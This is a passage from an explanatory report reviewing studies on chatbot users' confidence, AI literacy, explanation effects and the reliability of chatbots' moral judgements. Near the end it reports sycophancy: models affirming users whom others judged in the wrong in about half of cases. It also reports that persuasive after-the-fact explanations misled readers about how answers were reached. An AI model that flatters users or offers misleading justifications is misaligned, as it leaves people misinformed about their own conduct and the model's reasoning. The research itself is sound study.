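| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The display made the online participants feel that they understood the system better. But on the test, the two groups averaged only 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their ratings.

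Writing an explanation significantly lowered confidence only in the moderated group, whose members spent an average of 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 for the online group. The online participants stayed confident through the writing and the test, and lost confidence when they saw their scores. This suggests that explaining lowers people's confidence only if they try hard enough to notice where they get stuck, whereas a bad score is hard to overlook. The office worker gets something like a score on her emails but not on the advice about her friend.

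Chatbots can supply something like the coloured display themselves, because they readily give reasons for their answers. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a participant who used chatbots a lot but knew little about language models thought ChatGPT's explanation made it very clear how it had arrived at its answer. Another heavy user, who knew a lot about language models, said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Two people are weak evidence, but since both were heavy users, their disagreement presumably came from a difference in knowledge rather than use. If the chatbot tells the office worker that it recommended a private talk because loyalty matters, she may think she is seeing how it reached that recommendation, when the explanation is more text of the same kind.

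### Self-ratings against test scores

Most questionnaires on AI literacy ask people to rate their own knowledge. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) built a test instead, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test. It has 20 multiple-choice questions for university students, on topics such as what a token is, whether to check a chatbot's summary against the original paper, and what can go wrong when AI screens job applications. In a final study with 83 students, test scores predicted performance on tasks done with a chatbot better than the students' ratings of their own ChatGPT proficiency did.

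In *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026) gave 11 of these questions to 212 first-year engineering students at the University of Louisville in the first week of an introductory course. The students also rated themselves on ten statements such as "I can use generative AI tools to improve my work efficiency". Test scores and self-ratings were barely correlated (r = .07).

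The short test was not very reliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a test's questions are related, was .53 out of a maximum of 1, compared with .80 for the full GLAT. Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker, and the usual correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The self-ratings had an alpha of .77, so the corrected correlation is .07 / √(.53 × .77), or about .11. Poor reliability therefore can't explain the absence of a strong correlation, although with 212 students a corrected correlation of about .3 remains possible.

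Correlations in other samples fall in that range. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, compared test scores and self-ratings in 288 current and future teachers in Taiwan. The test questions described classroom situations. For example, participants had to say which task called for a high chatbot "temperature", a setting that makes output more varied (the answer was brainstorming). The correlations ranged from .07 to .24, depending on the kind of knowledge. The highest was between how well participants thought they understood the concepts and how well they did on the concept questions. Their confidence in their skill at using AI correlated at only .10 with their scores on practical and ethical use.

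A low correlation means that a person's self-rating is a poor predictor of her test score. It doesn't show that people overrate themselves, because the errors can go either way. Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into six groups. In one, 43 teachers rated themselves high and scored lower, while in another, 59 rated themselves low and scored about average. But the researchers had standardised all scores, so "overestimating" only meant standing higher among the other teachers on self-rating than on the test. The same two groups could appear even if every teacher had overrated herself.

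The same problem affects the Louisville averages, which were .64 for self-ratings and .58 for the test. The .06 difference doesn't measure overconfidence, because the .64 is an average agreement rating, converted from a seven-point scale to run from 0 to 1. Neither study asked people to predict their scores. The results show that how much people think they understand is loosely related to how much they do understand, but they don't establish whether the typical user thinks she knows more than she does.

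People who tend to say yes also score higher on self-ratings. The Louisville questionnaire contained seven true-or-false questions that Das and colleagues later dropped, and eight students had answered "true" to all but one of them. Another seven students had given the same rating to every statement about themselves. The researchers excluded these students, but others with a weaker tendency to say yes presumably stayed in.

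A list that mixes real AI terms with invented ones could test whether chatbot users think they know things they don't, as it did for personal finance. No published study appears to have given chatbot users such a list. The GLAT comes closest, with wrong answers such as the idea that a token is a reward for users who contribute data. But people who pick that answer may be guessing because they have to choose something, so their choice doesn't show that they believed they knew.

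### Do people who use chatbots more know more about them?

Das and colleagues split their students by experience. The 101 with more experience rated themselves higher than the other 111 did (.68 against .60) but scored lower on the test (.55 against .60). This looks like what the suspicion about the office worker predicts, that use makes people feel they understand more while their actual understanding stays the same or even declines.

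The difference on the test is small, though. Five percentage points on 11 questions is about half a question, and experience accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = .035).

The split also puts students with modest experience in the "high" group. Of its 101 members, 59 had chosen the option "I have used it intentionally more than a few times". Only nine students in the entire sample picked either of the top two options, for those who use AI tools every day or keep exploring new ones. Most of the high-experience students were not frequent users, yet Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may build confidence without understanding.

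Some of the questions may even penalise experience. The official answer to one is that generative AI is unlikely to give an accurate summary of the latest financial market trends, because its knowledge stops at a cut-off date. But by the autumn of 2025 many chatbots could search the web, and a student who had seen one do so might well have lost the mark. Another question is about which task generative AI can perform with high accuracy. The answer key accepts generating human-like text and rejects "Making ethical decisions in complex scenarios". That is reasonable for most purposes, but here it assumes part of what is in dispute. If the experienced students were 25 percentage points more likely to miss each of these two questions, that alone would produce almost the whole difference.

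There is also less reason to doubt the higher self-ratings than it may seem. They came from the statements about using AI tools (.70 against .53) and evaluating them (.67 against .54). The two groups hardly differed on the "awareness" statements, such as being able to identify the AI technology inside a product. A student who has used chatbots more and says she is better at using them is probably right. The ratings on the evaluation statements are more worrying, because these statements include being able to judge a tool's capabilities and limitations, and students' ratings on them were unrelated to their test scores (r = .01).

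Other studies find that people who use chatbots more know more about them. In an honours thesis, *Student Use of Large Language Models (LLMs) and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, Warner (2025) surveyed 80 students at the University of Utah, using a 20-question knowledge test and nearly the same self-rating scale as the Louisville study. Frequent users scored somewhat higher on the test (r = .25) and rated themselves a good deal higher (r = .53). In a sample of this size, chance would produce a gap this large between the two correlations less than one time in fifty. Self-ratings therefore seem to rise faster with use than knowledge does, although part of this difference must come from the scale's statements about skill, as in Louisville.

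Warner's results for students outside engineering fit the suspicion better. Their use correlated strongly with self-ratings (r = .70) but not detectably with test scores (r = .13). Among engineering students, the two correlations were about equal (.35 and .33). Perhaps people learn more from use when they already know enough to interpret what they see. However, the groups are small and the thesis compares many subgroups, so some striking differences would arise by chance.

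| Study | Self-ratings of those who use AI more | Test scores of those who use AI more | Self-ratings and test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Higher (.68 against .60) | Lower (.55 against .60) | r = .07 |
| Warner | Higher (r = .53) | Higher (r = .25) | r = .27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Did not measure use | Did not measure use | r = .07 to .24 |

None of these studies followed people over time or assigned anyone to use a chatbot. Students who know more about AI may use it more, and confident students may be more willing to try it. Zhang and colleagues asked about experience, but they meant lessons on AI. Mild overestimators formed a distinct group only among the teachers who had taken such lessons, which suggests that study can also make people feel they understand more.

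### Knowing how it works and knowing what it can do

Questions about tokens and training test only part of a person's understanding of chatbots. Another part is the ability to predict what a chatbot can do, and using chatbots may affect the two parts differently. In spring 2024, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (*GenAI-101*, 2025) measured both in 568 American undergraduates, about 60% of whom used chatbots daily or weekly.

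The students answered 14 questions about how language models work. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely a chatbot was to succeed at each of 17 tasks, such as saying where the current US president was born. The researchers ran the tasks five times on each of three popular chatbots and converted the success rates to the same five-point scale. A rating more than one point above the chatbots' actual performance counted as an overestimate. This measure comes closer than any of the self-ratings to comparing belief with fact on one scale, but the belief is about the chatbot, not the student's own understanding.

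Students overestimated the chatbots on roughly a third of the tasks and underestimated them on about one in eight. They often overestimated them on tasks that involved counting. For example, 84% thought a chatbot was very likely to be able to list five words that each contain exactly two a's, but the chatbots of the time tended to offer "banana", which has three.

Students who used chatbots more often did slightly better on the knowledge questions. Knowledge scores were 0.10 higher for each step up the frequency scale, with one unit of knowledge being roughly a standard deviation. For each additional unit of knowledge, the share of tasks that students overestimated was about 6.35 percentage points lower. (In a related result, Stephanie Tully and colleagues have found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.) But among students with equal knowledge, the share of tasks overestimated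 was 1.27 percentage points higher for each step up in use.

So frequent users' extra knowledge should partly offset their tendency to overestimate chatbots. It should reduce overestimates by 0.10 × 6.35, or about 0.6 points per step, which leaves a net increase of about 0.6 points, a tenth of one task out of 17. If everyday familiarity inflated beliefs about chatbots in this sample, it did so very little.

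The frequent users did not necessarily judge chatbots less accurately. A student who gives every task a higher rating will overestimate more often but also underestimate less often, and the researchers analysed only the link between use and overestimates. The computer science students, who tended to know more, underestimated chatbots more often than the others (15% of tasks against 12%). Knowledge may therefore mostly lower people's general expectations, and use may mostly raise them, without making people much better at telling which tasks a chatbot will fail.

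Mistaken beliefs seem to have inflated people's expectations of chatbots, and to have mattered more than how often people used them. Rismanchian and colleagues identified a group, 28% of the students, who thought that language models look up answers in a database and multiply step by step as humans do. This group rated chatbots "very likely" to succeed at most of the tasks.

The chatbots in this study date from March 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Some now work through a multiplication step by step, and many look things up. A student who expected too much of chatbots in 2024 and never changed her mind may be about right today. Her expectations about moral advice would need a separate test, because the study's 17 tasks covered facts, mathematics, counting, common sense, writing and one safety question, but no moral questions such as whether to report a friend.

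## How chatbot answers affect users' confidence

The students Rismanchian and colleagues surveyed judged chatbots in general, but the office worker must decide how much to believe a single answer. Researchers can study that decision most precisely with trivia, exam questions and logic puzzles, because these have right answers to compare people's confidence with.

### How much the wording gives away

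In an experiment for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

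The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each of the letters A to D a probability. If C gets 46% and the model picks C, its confidence is 46%. The explanation that follows may still sound quite certain. One suggested reason is that once the model has written "C", the most likely continuation is text that supports C.

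The researchers measured discrimination by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but people's confidence scored only 59% to 60%. The probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached readers. People who thought they knew a topic well were not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who didn't.

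People's calibration was also worse than the models', and on the exam questions this was mostly because people were too confident. Their overconfidence may partly reflect how the questions were selected. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who had learned from easier everyday questions that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident on such a set. This doesn't explain the result on discrimination, because a person whose estimates are all too high can still give higher estimates to the answers that are more likely to be right.

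### Length and stated doubt

In another experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and how much it wrote. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

People's confidence closely followed the confidence stated in the answers. It also rose with the length of the answer, although people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the nine-word responses (57%). The office worker's chatbot answers a question about her friend in several paragraphs, and that length may make her more confident in the answer without helping her judge whether it is right.

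The researchers also examined whether readers would do better if a model sounded unsure whenever its internal confidence was low. They selected the existing responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, but didn't test new participants. Both calibration and discrimination improved in this subset.

However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The remedy also works only if the model's internal probability tracks whether its answers are correct. For advice about a friend, nobody could check that without first deciding what counts as good advice.

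### Scores near 13, estimates near 17

People also misjudge how well they do when working with a chatbot. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logical-reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. Afterwards, they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

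In a second study, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without ChatGPT.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without ChatGPT (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

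In the second study, people overestimated themselves as much without ChatGPT as with it, so ChatGPT does not appear to have made them overconfident. It raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. Discrimination was also practically the same in both groups (62% with ChatGPT, 61% without). The first study found roughly twice as much bias with ChatGPT as without it, but its comparison group was an earlier sample tested by other researchers. The second study's comparison is fairer because it recruited both groups in the same way and offered them the same reward.

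The overestimate means something different when people use ChatGPT. Someone working alone overrates her own reasoning, but someone who copies ChatGPT's answers is in effect estimating ChatGPT's score, which averaged 13.65 when it worked alone. In the first study, 59% of participants described trusting ChatGPT heavily, for instance by pasting in the question and taking the answer. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent more than one message per question, though the first study's logs average 2.4, so some people must have sent many.

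Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve on its own. The average answer was 16.5 before the task and 17.7 after it. The answers vary too much for a scale of 0 to 20, so a few people must have entered larger numbers. But the average also rose in the two subgroups whose answers show no sign of this, from 16.5 to 17.7 and from 16.3 to 18.0. About 40 minutes of use, without scores as feedback, seems to have raised a belief that was already too high. This laboratory result is only weak evidence that use inflates belief, because no comparison group answered the same question twice without using ChatGPT in between.

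The numbers also depend on the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that one model answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Someone who gave the 20 problems to that model and guessed that 17 answers were correct would probably be underestimating.

### What "AI literacy" meant in these studies

People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, and this finding drew the most attention. One of the researchers, Robin Welsch, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The studies measured AI literacy with SNAIL, a questionnaire in which people rate themselves on 31 statements about their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. It has no test questions, so it measures how well people think they understand AI. Self-ratings of this kind bore little relation to test scores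 among the Louisville students and the Taiwanese teachers.

Only the technical self-ratings correlated with overestimation in both studies (r = .21 and .20), accounting for about 4% of the variation. The correlations for critical appraisal were .10 and .14, and those for practical use were .05 and .09. People who rated their technical understanding highly expected higher scores but did not score higher. In the second study, they were also somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (r = −.21), but this relationship was not significant in the first study.

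People who felt they understood AI overrated what they had achieved with it, which seems to support the suspicion about the office worker. But people who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may also be generous when guessing their scores, whether or not a chatbot is involved. The study can't settle this because the researchers did not give the questionnaire to the group without ChatGPT. If technical self-ratings had predicted overestimation in that group too, the cause would have been a general habit of self-flattery.

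### The same text from a chatbot

Chatbots can also change how well people think they understand a subject they ask about. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote their explanations and rated them. Before predicting, one group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the researchers had prepared. Another group received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing.

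The students who had asked ChatGPT showed the largest drop from their predictions to their later self-ratings. They also wrote less accurate explanations than students who had read the same words without a chatbot. This is a little surprising, because a chat should make it easier than a web search does to remember whose knowledge it is. Perhaps typing questions and waiting for replies distracted the students from the content, or perhaps they read less carefully because people can always ask a chatbot again.

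Part of the larger drop may have been justified, since students who wrote worse explanations should rate them lower. The result also needs repeating because each group had only roughly 34 students. If the result holds, it matters indirectly for moral advice. After discussing her friend with the chatbot, the office worker may feel that she could explain why a private talk is the right course. Having to write an explanation showed the students that they had expected too much of themselves, but nobody will ask her to write one.

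### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, which could help a reader spot a bad answer or could make it more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) with 125 high-school graduates and problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

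One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
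| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation. Only one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, and every kind of explanation raised acceptance of right answers by more than that. If anything, explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so even the larger differences between groups could be due to chance.

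A less prominent result is more informative about the understanding gap. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the time for the reasoning traces. But the one-sided arguments could not have described how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterwards to justify answers it was given, without access to R1's reasoning.

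People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% for those who did not, and their judgements were less accurate (56% correct compared with 67%). It isn't clear which came first, because participants rated the explanation after judging the answer. Accepting an answer may well make people view its reasoning more favourably.

A larger experiment gives firmer results on the effect of explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 Americans answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. When given no explanation, people agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones.

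Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 78% and with wrong answers to 83%. It also made people less curious. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, but only 28% did if it had one.

Links to sources worked better. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68%. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Those who clicked when Theta was wrong got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

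Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with a consistent explanation. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

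Both experiments measured whether people accepted particular answers. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, came closer to this report's question by asking 160 participants to rate the competence of systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw the pictures in colour, but for half of the items the researchers secretly gave the system a version without colour, which made it answer wrongly. Explanations generally raised participants' ratings of the system's competence, whether or not it was working properly, even though explanations such as one that mentioned a "large yellow shiny cylinder" should have let them work out that the system was bad at colours. These systems were not chatbots, and their explanations were only one sentence long.

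### Learning from feedback

Theta's users never found out which of its answers were wrong. People who do find out might learn when to trust a chatbot. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of users, describes this learning as a cycle in which a person asks for something, acts on the answer, looks at how it turned out and adjusts her trust. On that account, practice teaches people a lot, provided they can see how the answers turned out.

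*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how much people rely on an AI assistant that argues for answers over several rounds and is either consistently helpful or consistently misleading. When participants had no access to the true answers, their reliance did not differ significantly between the helpful and misleading assistants. When they did learn the true answers, they relied more on the helpful one.

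Even then, participants adjusted their reliance on the assistant less than they should have. Among those who learned that it had argued for a falsehood in four consecutive rounds, reliance fell to about chance (21%) only for people who had also been very confident in their own answer beforehand. The others still gave its advice some weight.

The same experiments give little support to the idea that conversation itself builds trust. Feedback changed people's reliance on written hints about as much as it changed their reliance on a chatbot they could talk to. The chatbot was more persuasive overall, but it did not gain extra trust from a good record. However, trust started high, which left little room for it to grow. A few rounds in an experiment also may not show the effect of using a chatbot for emails for a year.

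The kind of feedback matters too. Seeing their test scores lowered the confidence of Chromik and colleagues' online participants when writing an explanation had not. By contrast, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used metacognitive feedback, which is meant to make people monitor their own thinking. It reduced how much of the work people handed over to an AI assistant. But across 704 participants in five groups, neither the accuracy of their score predictions nor their discrimination differed significantly between groups. (On average, every group *under*estimated its score on the final test, by half a question to one question out of six, so people who have worked with AI don't always overrate themselves.)

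A total score can improve users' calibration, which is how well their overall confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy, but not their discrimination, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To improve discrimination, users need to know whether each answer was right, and the wrong answers need to share a recognisable feature, such as a reference to a source that can't be found. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) lists lack of feedback and a poor grasp of AI's limits as reasons users evaluate themselves superficially.

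### When no verdict comes back

Every experiment described here used questions with checkable answers, so applying the results to moral advice is an inference. I think the direction is fairly clear, though. Users seldom find out whether moral advice was right, so they probably learn more slowly from the chatbot's mistakes.

The office worker is likely to discover far more flawed emails than bad moral advice. Suppose she sends ten chatbot-drafted emails a week, a fifth of them are flawed, and she notices nine in ten of the flawed ones because a colleague is puzzled or a client complains. She will catch about 94 flawed emails a year (10 × 52 × 0.2 × 0.9). If she also asks one moral question a week, a fifth of the advice is bad, and she finds out about one in ten of the bad answers, she will catch about one piece of bad advice a year.

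Even that one case may teach her little, because her friend could react angrily to a private talk even if the advice was right, or repay the money even if it was poor. In the feedback experiments, participants learned the truth from the researchers and had no reason to argue with it. The office worker would have to decide for herself whether the outcome meant the chatbot was wrong, and she might well use the chatbot's own reasoning to do so.

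She can also check by asking someone whose judgement she respects, or by asking the chatbot again from her employer's point of view and seeing whether its verdict changes. A contradiction would be a warning sign however things turn out. Theta's users did respond to contradictions, although most still went along with the answer. But they saw both conflicting statements in a single paragraph, while she would have to think of asking twice.

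A lack of feedback would also preserve beliefs that are too low. A user who distrusts a chatbot's moral advice, and never sees it proved right, has no more reason to change her mind than one who trusts it. Missing feedback can therefore explain why an inflated belief persists, but not how it became inflated. Possible causes include long, confident answers and explanations that make people feel they understand how the machine works.

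## How good chatbots' moral judgement is when tested

Whether a user overrates a chatbot's moral judgement depends on the standard, and researchers have used at least five. Two compare a model with people, either the public or professional philosophers. The others ask whether its verdict survives a change of wording, whether it picks out the facts that matter, and whether it sides with whoever is asking. (Readers' ratings of the advice are not a sixth standard, because they measure perceived competence.)

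### Agreement with the public

Early results looked excellent. Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, rate the morality of 464 scenarios that ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. Its ratings correlated at .95 with people's, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025).

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues have since shown that a model's predictions can correlate strongly with human moral ratings and still differ from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how they collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people and compared the averages with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlation was high again, but the predictions clearly differed from the human ratings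 in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

A correlation shows only how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, not whether they match. Suppose people rate five acts from −10 (terrible) to 10 (admirable), and a model's ratings are always double theirs plus one:

| Act | People | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
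| Padding an expense claim | −4 | −7 | −3 |
| Jumping a queue | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Taking the stairs | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Lending a neighbour a ladder | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 4 | 9 | +5 |

The correlation is 1 even though every rating is wrong. This model would correctly rank padding a claim as worse than jumping a queue. But the office worker wants to know whether padding a claim is bad enough to report a friend for, and that depends on how wrong it is, not just on how it ranks.

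Grizzard and colleagues also found that one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings took 57 values. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average of many people's ratings can be almost any decimal, while a single prediction tends to be a round number. Both models are now old, so their results don't show how large current models' errors are, but the warning about correlations still applies.

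The public also holds differing moral views. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match people's judgements where most people agree but fail to capture the range of views where people disagree. Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In earlier studies, 1,675 Iranians had answered the same scenarios, some in Persian and some in a second language. Like most people, both models refused to keep the money in a lost wallet, to lie on a résumé, or to have lunch with a judge to win a case. The models did not always follow rules or always choose to save the most lives. Both refused to push a stranger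 off a footbridge to save five workers, but they approved of taking a ventilator from one's own son to save five other patients, as 55.5% of people did.

The main comparison uses one answer per question from each model, and where people split 55 to 45, siding with the majority proves little. Changes between versions may matter more to regular users. ChatGPT 5 made the same choices as ChatGPT 4 in 82.4% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched version 3.5 in only 70.6%. If the office worker has spent a year learning how her chatbot tends to judge, an update can make some of that knowledge out of date.

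### Agreement with philosophers

MoReBench is the expert-based test that Zhu and Lazar criticise. For each of its dilemmas, philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis should cover, and an automated judge checks a model's answer against the list. Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task, having them write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered in its own checklist | Score for its ordinary answer |
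|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

The checklists also contained more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' lists as the philosophers' lists contained points missing from the checklists. By Zhu and Lazar's count, 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

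The last row of the table complicates the optimistic reading, though, because Mistral 7B, a small, old model, produced better checklists than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even small models may have plenty of moral knowledge, as Zhu and Lazar conclude. Or any long list of sensible considerations might match most of what a philosopher writes down, in which case the test doesn't measure much. The office worker also gets an ordinary answer, not a checklist, so the right-hand column is closer to what she sees. She could probably get a better answer by asking for everything relevant to the decision before asking for a verdict.

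### The same case in other words

If a model gives two different verdicts on the same facts, at least one is wrong, even if we don't know which. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who is at fault. An AI model rewrote each post in several ways, and two reviewers confirmed in a sample of 100 that the conflict had not changed. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 then chose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault".

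| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same text, three runs) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added plea, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the telling | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The model got the post with no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, which counts in the models' favour. The last row is worrying because hardly anybody asks a chatbot to pick from five labels. When the models could reply freely, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of those replies gave no verdict, and free text is hard to sort into five categories (two people doing it agreed 66% of the time). But across all the format changes, 1,715 reversals cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed,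 and only 395 did the opposite.

Verdicts that no one was at fault were the least stable. Rewriting the post changed 54.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party. People presumably seek advice most when it isn't obvious who is in the wrong, so the verdicts they get would be less stable than average. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when only the format changed.

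People are not perfectly consistent either, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test any people. In Barabadi and colleagues' data, 65% of those who read about the lunch with the judge in Persian refused it, compared with 52% of those who read about it in English. Changing the point of view may also add some information, since a person who asks "Am I at fault?" seems to have doubts. Tests of consistency can reveal poor judgement, but a model could pass them and still be consistently wrong.

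### Picking out the facts that matter

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence about the models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 short moral cases and added irrelevant material: an emotional story placed before the case, needless details, or an unrelated chat. Eight contemporary models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added material, and software compared the lists for similarity of meaning. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same.

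Zhu and Lazar describe a study by Shaw and colleagues (2026) that seems to conflict with this result. In it, emotional distractions shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Both results could be right, because a model can list the same considerations both times but weigh them differently.

Kilov and colleagues' test also checks only whether a model ignores irrelevant facts. Sensitivity requires it to change its answer in response to relevant ones too. If the office worker adds that a junior colleague is about to take the blame for the missing money, a good adviser would treat the matter as more urgent. A model that gave the same stock list for every case of dishonesty would miss that urgency but still pass the test.

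Gender is one irrelevant fact that does seem to affect models' moral judgements. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports a bias in favour of women when models, including GPT-5 mini, assign blame in everyday conflicts. One form of this bias, tied to the other party in the conflict, was strong in disputes about relationships and communication and weaker in family disputes.

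### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts by people whom the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases.

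If a model backs users in 51% of the conflicts where they are in the wrong, its support is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a user is in the wrong in half of her conflicts, and the model backs her in 90% of the ones where she is in the right (the 90% is invented). When the model backs her, the chance that she is right is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51), or about 64%, not much better than the 50% she started with. When it criticises her, the chance that she is wrong is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.10), or about 83%, so she has more reason to take its criticism seriously than its praise.

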